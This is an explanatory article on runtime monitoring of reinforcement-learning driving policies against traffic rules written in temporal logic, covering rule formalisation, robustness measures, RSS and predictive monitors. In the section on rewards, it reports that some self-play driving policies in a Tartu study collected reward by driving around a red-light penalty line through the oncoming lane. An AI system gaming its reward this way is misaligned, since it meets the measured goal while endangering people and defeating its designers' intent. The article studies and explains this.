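# Runtime monitoring of reinforcement-learning driving policies against formal traffic rules

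## Learned driving policies and the programs that watch them

Runtime monitoring checks a system while it runs, complementing tests and proofs done beforehand. The requirements for an automated vehicle include traffic rules, such as stopping at a red light, keeping a safe distance and giving way to vehicles on the main road. Engineers can write such a rule as a formula in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. A separate program, the monitor, then evaluates the formula repeatedly during the drive. Monitoring matters most when the driving decisions come from a policy, a function that a computer has learned from experience, because nobody can tell how it will behave by reading its code.

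The kind of learning at issue is reinforcement learning, which works by trial and score. At each time step the learner is in some state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The policy is the function that picks the action. Xie and Liu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, use an example small enough to show all the parts. The ego vehicle (the one that the policy drives) has to cross an intersection without traffic lights while four other vehicles pass through at constant speed. The state is a list of 20 numbers, giving the position and velocity of all five vehicles. The action is one of nine accelerations between −4 and +4 m/s², and the policy picks a new one every quarter of a second. The reward deducts points for straying from 5 m/s and for being close to another vehicle. The learner tries to maximise the discounted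 sum of all rewards to come,

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t),\qquad s_0=s,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\gamma$, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. On a real road the vehicle never has the full state, only what its sensors deliver, so in practice a policy maps observations to actions.

Many methods train a second network alongside the policy. This is the critic, which estimates the sum above for a given state, or for a state and an action together, and training shifts the policy towards actions with a high estimate. A critic is in effect a forecast, and that makes it interesting for monitoring. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic on how clearly a vehicle obeys or breaks German motorway rules, and used its output as the cost by which a motion planner chooses a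 trajectory. (The vehicle there follows the planner, so the learned part is the forecast and not the driving.)

Policies also differ in what they output. Most reinforcement learners in simulated driving output throttle, brake and steering commands directly. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *PlanRL* that such commands give no insight into the path the vehicle will take. In their design, the policy outputs a forward acceleration and a sideways offset from the route. A planner turns these into a smooth trajectory within the vehicle's physical limits, and a simple controller follows it. A monitor can check a planned trajectory against the rules before the vehicle starts to follow it, whereas with single commands the monitor has to predict the next few seconds itself.

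### Why a reward does not secure obedience

Traffic rules usually enter the reward as one term among several. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists terms for safety, reaching the goal, comfort and rule compliance. A policy can therefore sometimes earn more total reward by breaking a rule and taking the penalty.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, by self-play, in which the same policy drives every moving vehicle in the simulation. A vehicle lost between 0 and 1 point for crossing a red light and gained 0.25 for reaching a waypoint on its route. The team then tested the policies in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the penalty at its maximum, and inspected 110 traffic-light violations by hand. About 16% were reward hacking, which means collecting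 reward in a way the designer did not intend. The penalty applied when a vehicle drove over a line across the lane entering the intersection, and in these cases the vehicle drove around the line through the oncoming lane.

In the other 84% of cases, the vehicle had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. CARLA counts this as a violation if the vehicle is not yet fully inside the intersection, but the training reward did not. Further training would not have resolved this difference in definitions. Gigaflow, an earlier self-play policy about ten times larger, ran very few red lights under what Sisask and colleagues believe was a very similar penalty. A reward can therefore work, but nobody knows in advance whether it will.

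Some traffic rules are not part of the reward. The Tartu policies received no penalty at stop lines, partly because the team has no general algorithm for deciding whether a vehicle has yielded. In 63 staged encounters between a vehicle on the main road and one behind a stop line, the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, and there were no collisions. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter, so the policy had apparently learned to avoid crashes without learning to respect right of way.

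Averaging also hides violations. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes a reward made directly from traffic rules. Each rule scores −1 if the action violates it, +1 if the action satisfies it and 0 if the rule does not apply, and the reward is the average score of the applicable rules. An action that satisfies three rules and breaks a fourth still averages +0.5. Xie and Liu found the same effect with collisions. One of their four learning methods earned a better average reward than another but crashed slightly more often (26 against 20 crashes in 20,000 runs), because crashes were too rare to affect the average noticeably. All four methods crashed at least once, although a slow optimiser had found a collision-free solution from every starting state. Xie and Liu recommend a safety mechanism at deployment.

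*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports trying stronger penalties. Rewards based on the distance to the stopping point did not produce consistent compliance, so the designers added a virtual leader, an imaginary vehicle ahead, to make the ego vehicle stop more reliably.

### Why not prove it beforehand

Model checking, the classical method of proof, explores every possible execution of a discrete model and either confirms that all of them satisfy a formula or produces a counterexample. This is impossible for a vehicle in traffic, which has infinitely many states. Reachability analysis instead takes a region of starting states, propagates it through the network and the equations of motion, and checks whether the result includes any forbidden state. Each step must overestimate the region slightly, and the errors compound. Manganaris, Giammarino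 and colleagues (2026) report in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that such methods have mostly succeeded on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars, and that they rely on highly accurate, deterministic models.

Verification tools are improving but are still far from handling driving policies. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) still call scalability the central obstacle and write that current solvers do not handle the network sizes and dynamics of autonomy applications. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the upper limit at roughly 64 to 512 neurons for tools that verify a network as software, line by line. Xie and Liu's policies already have 512 neurons in their hidden layers, though they can only speed up and slow down among point-shaped vehicles.

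The proof needs a model of everyone else on the road, and it covers only the behaviour that model allows. This problem is harder than solver speed, and a faster solver would not fix it. Engineers can also search for violations in simulation, a method called falsification, but finding none does not prove that none exist.

### What a monitor does

A monitor checks the drive in progress rather than all possible drives. According to Bollig (2026) in *Runtime Verification*, it observes an execution step by step and produces a verdict from what it has observed so far. It needs no access to the policy's internals.

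A monitor might check the rule that a vehicle must halt at a stop sign. Perhaps ten times a second, it adds the latest positions and speeds to the trace, the record of the drive so far. It works out the predicates, which are elementary conditions such as "in the stop region" or "standing still". It then evaluates the rule formula on the trace and gives a verdict, which some part of the vehicle acts on. The verdict can be "violated", "satisfied" or "inconclusive". The rule "never cross a red light" can be violated at any moment, but it cannot be satisfied while the drive continues, because there may be another light ahead. Its verdict therefore stays inconclusive until the vehicle crosses a red light or the drive ends.

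Monitors differ in what they do after reaching a verdict. Some only alert a safety driver or write a record for accident investigators. Others intervene by rejecting the planned trajectory or triggering the brakes. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) distinguishes passive monitoring from enforcement and explains why enforcement is harder in physical systems than in software. An enforcer can halt a program that is about to do something forbidden, or hold back its outputs until they are harmless. Neither is possible with a car at motorway speed, so the enforcer has to supply a correct action immediately. A component that overrides a policy in this way is usually called a shield, which *Follow the STARs* (2025) defines as a mechanism that monitors the proposed actions and replaces them where necessary to satisfy a formal specification.

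Timing matters for both kinds. An alarm raised at the moment of a violation helps only investigators, and even an earlier alarm may come too late for any available action to prevent the violation. For this reason, predictive monitors also evaluate what could happen next.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists several kinds of runtime monitor for learned drivers that do not check traffic rules, including detectors of inputs unlike the training data, predictors of misbehaviour and probes of a network's internal activations. These can be valuable, but a detector of unfamiliar inputs cannot identify which traffic rule the vehicle is about to break, because that requires the rule to be written as a formula.

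### The language of the rules

Linear temporal logic (LTL) uses "and", "or", "not" and "implies" to combine statements that are true or false at each time step, and adds operators for time. Traffic rules mostly use four of these time operators.

| Operator | Symbol | Meaning | Traffic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | G | true now and at every later step | The ego vehicle always keeps to the speed limit. |
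| eventually | F | true now or at some later step | The ego vehicle eventually leaves the intersection. |
| until | U | the first condition holds at every step until the second becomes true, which must happen | The ego vehicle stays behind the line until it has priority. |
| once | P | true at some step in the past | The ego vehicle once stood still at the stop line. |

The operator "once" suits a monitor well because the monitor can evaluate it from the trace already recorded. It also shows a limitation of LTL. Suppose the rule is "always, if the ego vehicle is in an intersection, it once stood still at a stop line". A vehicle that stopped properly at the first intersection of the day then satisfies the formula at every later one, even without braking.

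Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time bounds to the operators of linear temporal logic (LTL), so a rule can require, for example, that the vehicle stood still at some point in the last ten seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the time bounds and works on real-valued signals such as speed and distance. Its predicates compare a signal with a threshold, as in "the gap to the vehicle ahead is at least 30 metres". In LTL and MTL, this predicate is simply false whether the gap is 29 metres or 2 metres. STL can also express how far each gap falls short of the threshold, as a signed margin called robustness.

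### From WiseMove to the present

These logics are older than learned driving. LTL dates from 1977 and STL from 2004. An early attempt to apply such formulas to a driver trained by reinforcement learning came from the University of Waterloo, where Lee, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2019), in *WiseMove*, built a framework around a simulated intersection with a compulsory stop and up to six other vehicles. Five learned policies each controlled one manoeuvre (keep lane, stop, wait, follow, change lane), and another learned policy chose between them. One of the traffic rules was

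$$\mathsf{G}\,(\text{in\_stop\_region} \Rightarrow (\text{in\_stop\_region}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{has\_stopped\_in\_stop\_region})),$$

or in words: whenever the vehicle is in the stop region, it remains there until it has stopped.

The monitor was first used in training, where it checked the formulas at every time step. A violation ended the episode with a large negative reward. Adding extra formulas raised the success rate of the stopping manoeuvre from 46 to 94 out of 100 episodes on average, with the same amount of training.

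The vehicle then used the monitor to choose its manoeuvres. A tree search simulated possible sequences of manoeuvres from the current state, the monitor checked each simulated future, and the vehicle took the most promising next manoeuvre. Without the search, 4.24% of episodes ended in a rule violation and 4.41% in a collision. With it, the figures fell to 0.60% and 1.40%. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the search, because the runs without it averaged over ten freshly trained policies, while all the runs with it used a single policy that had already reached 92% success. The search also looked ahead inside a simulation, where every vehicle follows known equations. So although the controller was a reinforcement-learning policy, the kind of controller this section covers, the size of the improvement may not carry over to a real road.

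Much of the work since then has gone into formalizing the rules. Esterle and colleagues and Maierhofer and colleagues each put motorway rules into temporal logic in 2020. In *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) trace the work from there to right of way and traffic lights at urban intersections. They also find that many planning systems now include a monitoring component. Most research still covers only some of the rules, and they call encoding even one jurisdiction's whole traffic code "daunting".

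There is less work on monitoring learned policies. A survey by Manganaris and colleagues separates monitors that use an explicit formula from those that rely on heuristics, such as known failure states or unfamiliar inputs. The successful deployments on real robots that it cites, mostly robot arms, use heuristic monitors. Efficient general-purpose algorithms exist for monitoring temporal-logic formulas, but few were designed for learned policies, and the survey leaves precise, formula-based monitoring of complex robots to future research.

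## Turning a traffic rule into a formula that can be measured

Before a monitor can check a traffic rule, someone has to write the rule as a formula and make decisions that the law leaves open. The German rule on following distance is a good example because it is familiar and has an awkward exception. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) translates it into a formula labelled R_G1, along with eight other motorway rules. Later work on predicting violations builds on this version.

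### From legal text to formula

The first step was to collect the legal sources. For R_G1, these are § 4(1) of the German Road Traffic Regulation and Article 13(5) of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that many countries base their traffic laws on. The German paragraph covers both the distance a driver must keep and when a driver may brake, so it became two rules.

Next, Maierhofer and colleagues rewrote the rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers could check it before it was translated into logic. In their version, the ego vehicle must stay far enough behind the vehicles in its lane to avoid a collision even if they stop suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the ego vehicle must restore the safe distance within a set time $t_c$ after the cut-in begins.

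They then picked out the predicates and combined them:

$$\mathsf{G}\Big(\text{same\_lane}\wedge\text{in\_front}\wedge\neg\,\mathsf{P}_{[0,t_c]}\big(\text{cut\_in}\wedge\mathsf{prev}\,\neg\text{cut\_in}\big)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{safe\_distance}\Big)$$

$\mathsf{P}$ is the operator "once", now with time bounds, and $\mathsf{prev}$ means "at the previous time step". The original paper writes O for "once" and P for "previous". The inner bracket is true only at the step where a cut-in begins. The formula requires a safe gap to any vehicle ahead in the ego vehicle's lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in during the last $t_c$ seconds. The monitor evaluates the formula for every vehicle within sensor range.

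Each predicate needs its own definition. Two vehicles are in the same lane if they occupy at least one common lane, even partly. A vehicle is in front if its rear bumper is ahead of the ego vehicle's front bumper. It is cutting in if it occupies more than one lane, one of these is the ego vehicle's, and it is heading towards the ego vehicle's side. The gap is safe if it exceeds

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v_{\text{ego}}^2}{2\,b_{\text{ego}}}-\frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2\,b_{\text{lead}}}+v_{\text{ego}}\,t_d,$$

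where $v$ is speed, $b$ the strongest possible braking and $t_d$ the reaction time. The first two terms are the braking distances of the two vehicles, and the last is how far the ego vehicle travels before its brakes act.

The last step is to choose the parameter values. Maierhofer and colleagues set $t_c$ to 3 seconds and the reaction time to 0.3 seconds, and assumed that the ego vehicle can brake at 10 m/s² and other vehicles at 10.5 m/s², all of which they list as user-defined parameters. Most human drivers take longer than 0.3 seconds to react, but they wrote the rules for automated vehicles, which react faster.

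Turning rules into formulas takes time and requires people who understand both traffic law and logic. Researchers have tried to automate the work. For example, the survey by Manas and colleagues cites TR2MTL, a 2024 framework that uses a language model to write the formulas.

### A number instead of true or false

Gressenbuch and Althoff, in *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, rewrote R_G1 and two of the other rules in signal temporal logic, so that each rule has a robustness value as well as a verdict. They put each predicate in the form $g(x)\ge 0$, so that $g(x)$ is itself the robustness. The value of a longer formula at time step $k$ follows from the values of its parts:

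$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(\neg\varphi,k)&=-\rho(\varphi,k)\\
\rho(\varphi\vee\psi,k)&=\max\{\rho(\varphi,k),\,\rho(\psi,k)\}\\
\rho(\varphi\wedge\psi,k)&=\min\{\rho(\varphi,k),\,\rho(\psi,k)\}\\
\rho(\mathsf{G}_I\,\varphi,k)&=\min_{k'\in k+I}\rho(\varphi,k')\\
\rho(\varphi\,\mathsf{S}_I\,\psi,k)&=\max_{k'\in k-I}\min\Big\{\rho(\psi,k'),\min_{k'<k''<k}\rho(\varphi,k'')\Big\}
\end{aligned}$$

The value of an "and" is the lowest value among its parts, and the value of an "or" is the highest. "Always" takes the lowest value in the time interval $I$. The last line defines "since", which means that $\psi$ was true at some past step and $\varphi$ has held at every step between then and now. If $\varphi$ is trivially true, "since" becomes "once", which takes the highest value in the past interval. An implication $\varphi\Rightarrow\psi$ means "not $\varphi$, or $\psi$", so its value is $\max\{-\rho(\varphi),\rho(\psi)\}$.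 A rule about all vehicles ahead takes the lowest value found for any of them.

Gressenbuch and Althoff need only past-time operators because they evaluate the rule again at every step. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, defines robustness recursively in the same way but with future-time operators, and derives "always" as "not eventually not".

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s and the car ahead at 25 m/s. Both can brake at 8 m/s², and the reaction time is 0.3 seconds. The safe distance is then

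$$\frac{30^2}{16}-\frac{25^2}{16}+30\cdot 0.3=56.25-39.06+9\approx 26.2\text{ m}.$$

The predicate "safe distance" has a robustness of about +13.8 at a gap of 40 metres and about −6.2 at a gap of 20 metres. If the gap shrinks from 40 to 20 metres at constant speeds, the robustness of "always safe distance" over the whole stretch is also about −6.2.

If the car ahead has just begun to cut in, 20 metres in front, the predicate is still −6.2, but the rule does not apply for the next three seconds, so the monitor reports no violation. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed, the gap shrinks to 5 metres by the time the exemption ends, which is 21.2 metres too short, and the monitor reports a violation. Braking at 2 m/s² for those three seconds would prevent this. The ego vehicle would then be travelling at 24 m/s with a gap of 14 metres, and would need only 4.1 metres because it would be slightly slower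 than the car ahead.

The example also shows that the formula is more lenient than the sentence it came from, because it allows extra time after every cut-in, not only those that make the gap too short. If the car moves in 30 metres ahead, the gap is safe at first. If the ego vehicle then does nothing, the gap becomes unsafe within a second, but the monitor reports no violation until the three seconds are over.

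### A different rule for the same gap

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) closes this hole. It is a model of careful driving which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed, partly to settle who is to blame for a collision. Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, wrote its rules for distances in signal temporal logic. For vehicles in the same lane the formula is

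$$\mathsf{G}\big((S\wedge\mathsf{X}\,\neg S)\Rightarrow\mathsf{X}\,R\big),$$

where $S$ means that the gap is safe, $\mathsf{X}$ means "at the next step" and $R$ is the proper response. An unsafe gap is therefore not yet a violation. Once the gap becomes unsafe, the vehicle behind may accelerate at no more than 5.5 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds. After that it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. R_G1 has no such requirement during its three seconds and only checks the gap afterwards.

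The proper response also requires the vehicle in front not to brake harder than 10 m/s². If it brakes harder, the formula is false even though the ego vehicle did nothing wrong. The monitor therefore has to check the individual predicates to identify which vehicle broke the rule.

The RSS safe distance allows for the worst case during the response time:

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{v_b\,t_r+\tfrac{1}{2}a\,t_r^2+\frac{(v_b+a\,t_r)^2}{2\,b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}},\;0\right\}.$$

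Here $v_b$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the vehicles behind and in front, $t_r$ is the response time, $a$ is the greatest acceleration during that time, $b_{\min}$ is the braking required of the vehicle behind, and $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking of the vehicle in front. The formula gives 118.5 metres for the two cars in the example. The table also includes the Chinese motorway rule, which requires a fixed 100 metres above 100 km/h.

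| Rule, with the ego vehicle at 30 m/s and the car ahead at 25 m/s | Required gap | A gap of 40 m is |
|---|---|---|
| R_G1, parameters of Maierhofer and colleagues | 24.2 m | 15.8 m more than required |
| R_G1, both vehicles brake at 8 m/s² | 26.2 m | 13.8 m more than required |
| Chinese motorway rule (Article 80) | 100 m | 60 m too short |
| RSS, parameters of Hekmatnejad and colleagues | 118.5 m | 78.5 m too short |

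Most of the difference between the two models comes from their assumptions about braking. With these parameters, RSS allows for a follower that brakes at only 4 m/s² behind a leader that brakes at 10 m/s², whereas R_G1 assumes that both vehicles can brake almost equally hard. Although RSS requires long following distances, Hekmatnejad and colleagues found few violations by human drivers in the recorded motorway traffic they checked, when they assumed that drivers react quickly. The same formula can be used to monitor a learned policy, because the monitor needs only the trace, but the finding about human drivers does not apply to such a policy.

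RSS also sets the required distance to zero when the formula gives a negative value. R_G1 does not, which does not change a true-or-false verdict but distorts the robustness. If the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s behind a car at 30 m/s, both able to brake at 8 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of −25.25 metres. A gap of one metre then has a robustness of +26.25, nearly double the value for the 40-metre gap in the earlier example.

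### Numbers for lanes and cut-ins

Unlike a distance, the predicate "in the same lane" is not already a number, so Gressenbuch and Althoff measure how far a vehicle would have to move sideways to change whether it is true. If lanes are 3.5 metres wide and cars are 1.8 metres wide, a car in the centre of the ego vehicle's lane would have to move 2.65 metres to leave it completely, so its value is +2.65. A car in the centre of the next lane is 0.85 metres from the line, so its value is −0.85. They calculate this for each vehicle relative to the other's lanes and keep the smaller value.

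The predicate "in a single lane" works similarly. Its value is the distance between the side of the car and the nearest line, which is +0.85 for a centred car and becomes negative when the car crosses the line.

The value of "cut-in" then follows from the rules for "and", "or" and "not", but this combines distances in metres with an angle in radians. Suppose a car is halfway across the line and heading towards the ego vehicle's lane at an angle of 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees. It is 0.9 metres over the line, which gives both lane conditions a value of 0.9. Its centre is 1.75 metres to the side of the ego vehicle's. The predicate takes the minimum of 0.9, 0.9, 1.75 and 0.05, so the angle alone decides its value, but only because angles in radians are small numbers.

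Gressenbuch and Althoff therefore divide each quantity by the largest value it can plausibly take: 200 metres for distances along the road, 20 metres for sideways distances and π for angles. They also clip the results to the range from −1 to 1. In the example this gives 0.045, 0.045, 0.088 and 0.016. The angle is still the smallest, but the next smallest value is now about 3 times as large instead of 18 times.

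Scaling can even change which quantity the value of the whole rule reflects. Suppose the gap is again 20 metres with no recent cut-in, and both cars are driving straight ahead in the centre of their lane. Without scaling, the condition "no recent cut-in" has a value of 0.85, because the car ahead is 0.85 metres from the nearest line. That is the smallest value on the left of the implication, so R_G1 is $\max\{-0.85,\,-6.2\}=-0.85$. It would still be −0.85 if the gap were only 5 metres. With scaling, the two values become −0.043 and −0.031, and R_G1 takes the larger, −0.031, which reflects the gap. Once the gap is more than 8.5 metres too short, however, the value of the rule again reflects the sideways distance. Scaling distances along the road by 100 metres instead of 200 would halve that limit. The sign of the rule's value is correct throughout, but its size can be misleading, so it is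 worth recording the values of the individual predicates as well.

These values also ignore motion. A car 0.85 metres outside the lane gets −0.85 whether it is driving parallel to the line or about to cross it. Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, instead base the value on predictions from a model of how the vehicles move. They tested this on recorded traffic and in a trajectory planner, which obeyed the rules by a wider margin than the human drivers in the recordings. The comparison does not show how a learned policy would behave, because the controller was a planner with the robustness measure built in.

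### When is braking unnecessary?

The other half of § 4(1) forbids abrupt braking without a reason. In the original version of this rule, R_G2, an ego vehicle with a safe gap to the car ahead counts as braking unnecessarily if its acceleration is more than 2 m/s² below that car's. Gressenbuch and Althoff objected that the result then depends on whether the car ahead speeds up. If that car accelerates at 1.5 m/s² while the ego vehicle slows gently at 1 m/s², the difference is 2.5 m/s² and the ego vehicle has broken the rule.

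The revised rule, G2*, always permits braking of up to 2 m/s². It permits harder braking only if the gap to the vehicle directly ahead is already unsafe, or if that vehicle is also braking and the ego vehicle brakes at most 2 m/s² harder than it does. The rule no longer considers vehicles further ahead, because abrupt braking by any of them would otherwise justify abrupt braking by the ego vehicle.

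G2* is probably closer to the purpose of the law, but it also has a gap, because only another vehicle in the lane can justify hard braking. A policy violates the formula if it brakes hard for fallen cargo on an empty road, or for a car that is clearly about to cut in but has not reached the line.

Both papers also contain what look like misprints in their formulas. In R_G2 as printed, a vehicle brakes unnecessarily if negative acceleration *implies* one of the listed conditions. An implication with a false premise is true, so a vehicle that is not slowing down would count as braking unnecessarily. The definition needs "and" in place of "implies". In the second paper, the robustness of "brakes abruptly" is the vehicle's acceleration minus the threshold of −2 m/s². For a vehicle braking at 5 m/s², this gives −5 − (−2) = −3, and a negative value means that the vehicle is not braking abruptly.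 The subtraction should be reversed, which gives +3.

The programs behind the papers were presumably correct, because the results they produced would be implausible under the printed definitions. Maierhofer and colleagues found that 94.93% of vehicles obeyed R_G2, and Gressenbuch and Althoff found violations of G2* in 0.02% of time steps.

### Thresholds from human driving

Some traffic rules set no numerical threshold. In China, a driver changing lanes must not "impede" other vehicles, and a turning driver must not "interfere" with traffic going straight. *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) derives thresholds for these terms from recordings of human drivers on congested motorways and at city intersections.

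They applied two principles. "No Crashes" means that a manoeuvre must leave enough room to avoid a collision, and "No Changes" means that it must not make other drivers change what they are doing. For lane changes, they treated the driver behind as disturbed if that driver braked harder than 0.7 m/s² or strayed further from the centre of the lane than drivers normally do. An optimiser then fitted a line to 767 lane changes to separate the acceptable ones from the rest. The resulting minimum distance to the vehicle behind, in metres, is

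$$d=13.6-3.4\,\Delta v,$$

where $\Delta v$ is the ego vehicle's speed minus that of the vehicle behind, in m/s. The formula holds for differences between −10.7 and 4. Below that range the minimum is 50 metres, and above it zero. A vehicle that moves in 5 m/s slower than the one behind needs 30.6 metres.

Human drivers vary so much that no line separates acceptable maneuvers from violations well. The line chosen for lane changes misclassified 160 acceptable ones as violations, a false-positive rate of 24%, and missed 8 violations. This is a strange balance for a monitor meant for government enforcement, especially since Yu and colleagues want few false accusations. For left turns, they chose a minimum time difference of 3.4 seconds, which produced 9 false accusations and missed 42 violations.

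The thresholds also depend on the analysis. *No driver, No Regulation?* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, used a fixed minimum gap of 14 metres and a minimum time to collision of 2.3 seconds. Suppose a vehicle moves in 20 metres ahead of another that is 5 m/s faster. The time to collision is 4 seconds, so the manoeuvre meets both minimums and is legal under the earlier version. The published version, which uses the same law and motorway dataset, counts it as a violation.

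Whether a legal threshold should follow human behaviour is open to dispute. Yu and colleagues argue that people will not accept penalties under a standard that most drivers fail, and that thresholds from safety models tend to be too strict. For example, 84.46% of the monitored vehicles violated the fixed distances in Chinese law, largely because of congestion. Only 62.92% of the German drivers in Maierhofer and colleagues' data complied with R_G1.

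However, a threshold fitted to common behaviour makes common behaviour legal by definition. A learned policy that passes such a monitor has done no worse than typical drivers on the recorded roads, but a court might still rule against it. Maierhofer and colleagues argue for precision on different grounds, saying that traffic law is vague because courts have to decide cases with little evidence, whereas an automated vehicle records enough to apply an exact rule.

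### When the formula misstates the law

A monitor can evaluate a formula perfectly and still be wrong about the law. Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, consider the rule that a vehicle at a red light must stop before the line. A straightforward formula is

$$\mathsf{G}\big(\text{at\_intersection}\wedge\text{red\_light}\Rightarrow\text{before\_line}\wedge\text{stopped}\big).$$

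This formula lacks the exception that allows a driver to cross the line to let an ambulance through. A monitor using the formula would raise a false alarm in that case, and if the monitor could also override the policy, it would delay the ambulance. Manas and Paschke add an alternative to the right-hand side: "or a priority vehicle is behind and the ego vehicle crosses the line".

The repaired formula may be too permissive. It allows crossing whenever a priority vehicle is behind, regardless of how far away that vehicle is or whether there is cross traffic. The results also depend heavily on how the predicates are defined. If "at the intersection" becomes true 30 metres before the line, a vehicle braking normally for the light already violates the formula because it has not yet stopped. The Tartu policies described earlier had a similar problem, because the simulator and the training reward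 defined running a red light differently.

Such errors spread to everything that uses the formula. A predictor trained on its verdicts learns to forecast the wrong event, and a policy trained on its robustness learns to satisfy the wrong rule. More driving data will not expose the mistake if the formula also supplies the labels, because the predictor will only match the formula more closely. Someone has to compare the verdicts with the law. Lawyers can review the plain-language version of each rule, as Maierhofer and colleagues intended, and engineers can inspect the cases that the monitor flags in recorded traffic. According to Yu and colleagues, Esterle and colleagues inspected the cases flagged by their own formulas and corrected the misjudgements over successive rounds.

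## What counts as a violation when the trajectory is not finished

Even a formula that states the law correctly is true or false only of a complete trace, and a monitor has only a partial one while the vehicle is driving. Suppose a car is 60 metres from the stop line at a red light and approaching at 15 m/s. It has broken no rule yet, but if it keeps its speed, it will cross the line in four seconds. The monitor should raise an alarm before then, and the right moment depends on what "violation" means for an unfinished trace.

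### Three verdicts

The standard definition considers every way in which the trace could continue. If $x$ is the trace so far, $y$ a continuation and $\varphi$ the rule formula, the verdict is

$$\begin{cases}\text{satisfied} & \text{if } xy \text{ satisfies } \varphi \text{ for every } y,\\ \text{violated} & \text{if } xy \text{ violates } \varphi \text{ for every } y,\\ \text{inconclusive} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

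The first two verdicts are final, as Bollig proves, because they already cover everything that could still happen.

The verdicts a monitor can reach during the drive depend on the formula. It can report a violation of "never cross a red light", but not that the rule is satisfied. For "the ego vehicle eventually leaves the intersection", the monitor reports "satisfied" when the vehicle leaves, but it can never report "violated", because a car that has blocked the intersection for an hour might still move.

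Some formulas never receive either verdict. For example, "whenever the indicator is on, it eventually goes off again" can't be decided at any point, because the indicator may still go off, and it may also come on again later and stay on. Bollig calls the beginning of a trace "ugly" if no extension of it leads to a final verdict. Adding a time limit solves the problem, because a vehicle misses a deadline at a definite moment.

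A real drive ends, so its trace is finite. For finite traces, *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale that splits "inconclusive" in two. A formula is currently satisfied if it would be true if the trace ended now, but some continuation would make it false. It is currently violated if it would be false if the trace ended now, but some continuation would make it true. The red-light rule is currently satisfied until the car crosses, whereas the rule about leaving the intersection is currently violated while the car is in it.

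### Leaving out impossible continuations

"Every continuation" includes some that no car could follow. When the car is one metre from the line and moving at 15 m/s, it is still logically possible for it to be standing still at the next time step. The verdict on the red-light rule therefore stays inconclusive until the car has crossed, and the monitor gives no warning beforehand.

A predictive monitor considers only the continuations that a model of the system allows. "Violated" then means that none of these continuations satisfies the formula. A crude model might have four states: approaching, too close to stop, stopped, and over the line. An approaching car can stop or get too close to stop, but once it is too close, it can only go over the line.

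To obtain verdicts from the model, a program translates the formula and its negation into separate Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton is a finite graph that reads an endless sequence of observations and accepts it if the path through the graph keeps returning to certain marked states. The program then combines each automaton with the model so that they advance together, which leaves only the sequences that the model allows and the automaton accepts.

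During the drive, the monitor tracks where the trace has led in both combinations. Violation is certain once the combination built from the formula has no accepted path left, and satisfaction is certain once the one built from the negation has none. While the car is approaching the line, both still have accepted paths. Once it is too close to stop, every path crosses the line, so the verdict changes to "violated" before the car gets there.

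In *Predictive Varanus*, Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026) applied this construction to a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear waste store. After a high radiation reading, their model allows the rover only to return to the entrance and abort. Two events before the rover aborted, the monitor therefore reported that the mission could not be completed.

That rover is physically able to drive on, but the verdict was certain because the model also described the rules its controller was supposed to follow. Nobody has a comparable model of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A monitor for such a policy can use a model of the vehicle, but then a violation becomes certain only when the vehicle can no longer physically avoid it.

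Predictive Varanus also has a separate verdict for a trace that does not fit the model. This verdict is necessary because, if the model allows no continuation of the trace, "every continuation satisfies the formula" and "every continuation violates it" are both trivially true. For a car, this could happen if the model assumes a dry road and the car is braking on ice. The monitor should then report that its assumptions no longer hold, instead of giving a verdict based on them.

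The cost rises steeply with the size of the model. In stress tests on artificial models, Ferrando and colleagues measured these times:

| States in the model | Preparation before the run | Prediction time per event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 s | 0.2 ms |
| 50 | 1.8 s | 7.6 ms |
| 100 | 25 s | 65 ms |
| 200 | about 390 s | 700 to 760 ms |

A monitor that checks ten times a second has 100 milliseconds per check, so 200 states are already too many. Dividing the approach to the stop line into steps of 1 metre and 1 m/s gives about 900 states. The comparison is rough, because almost every state in the test models was connected to every other, while a car can only reach a few neighbouring states. Ferrando and colleagues also regard the slowness as a limitation of their prototype, and they could replace its predictive part with a faster one.

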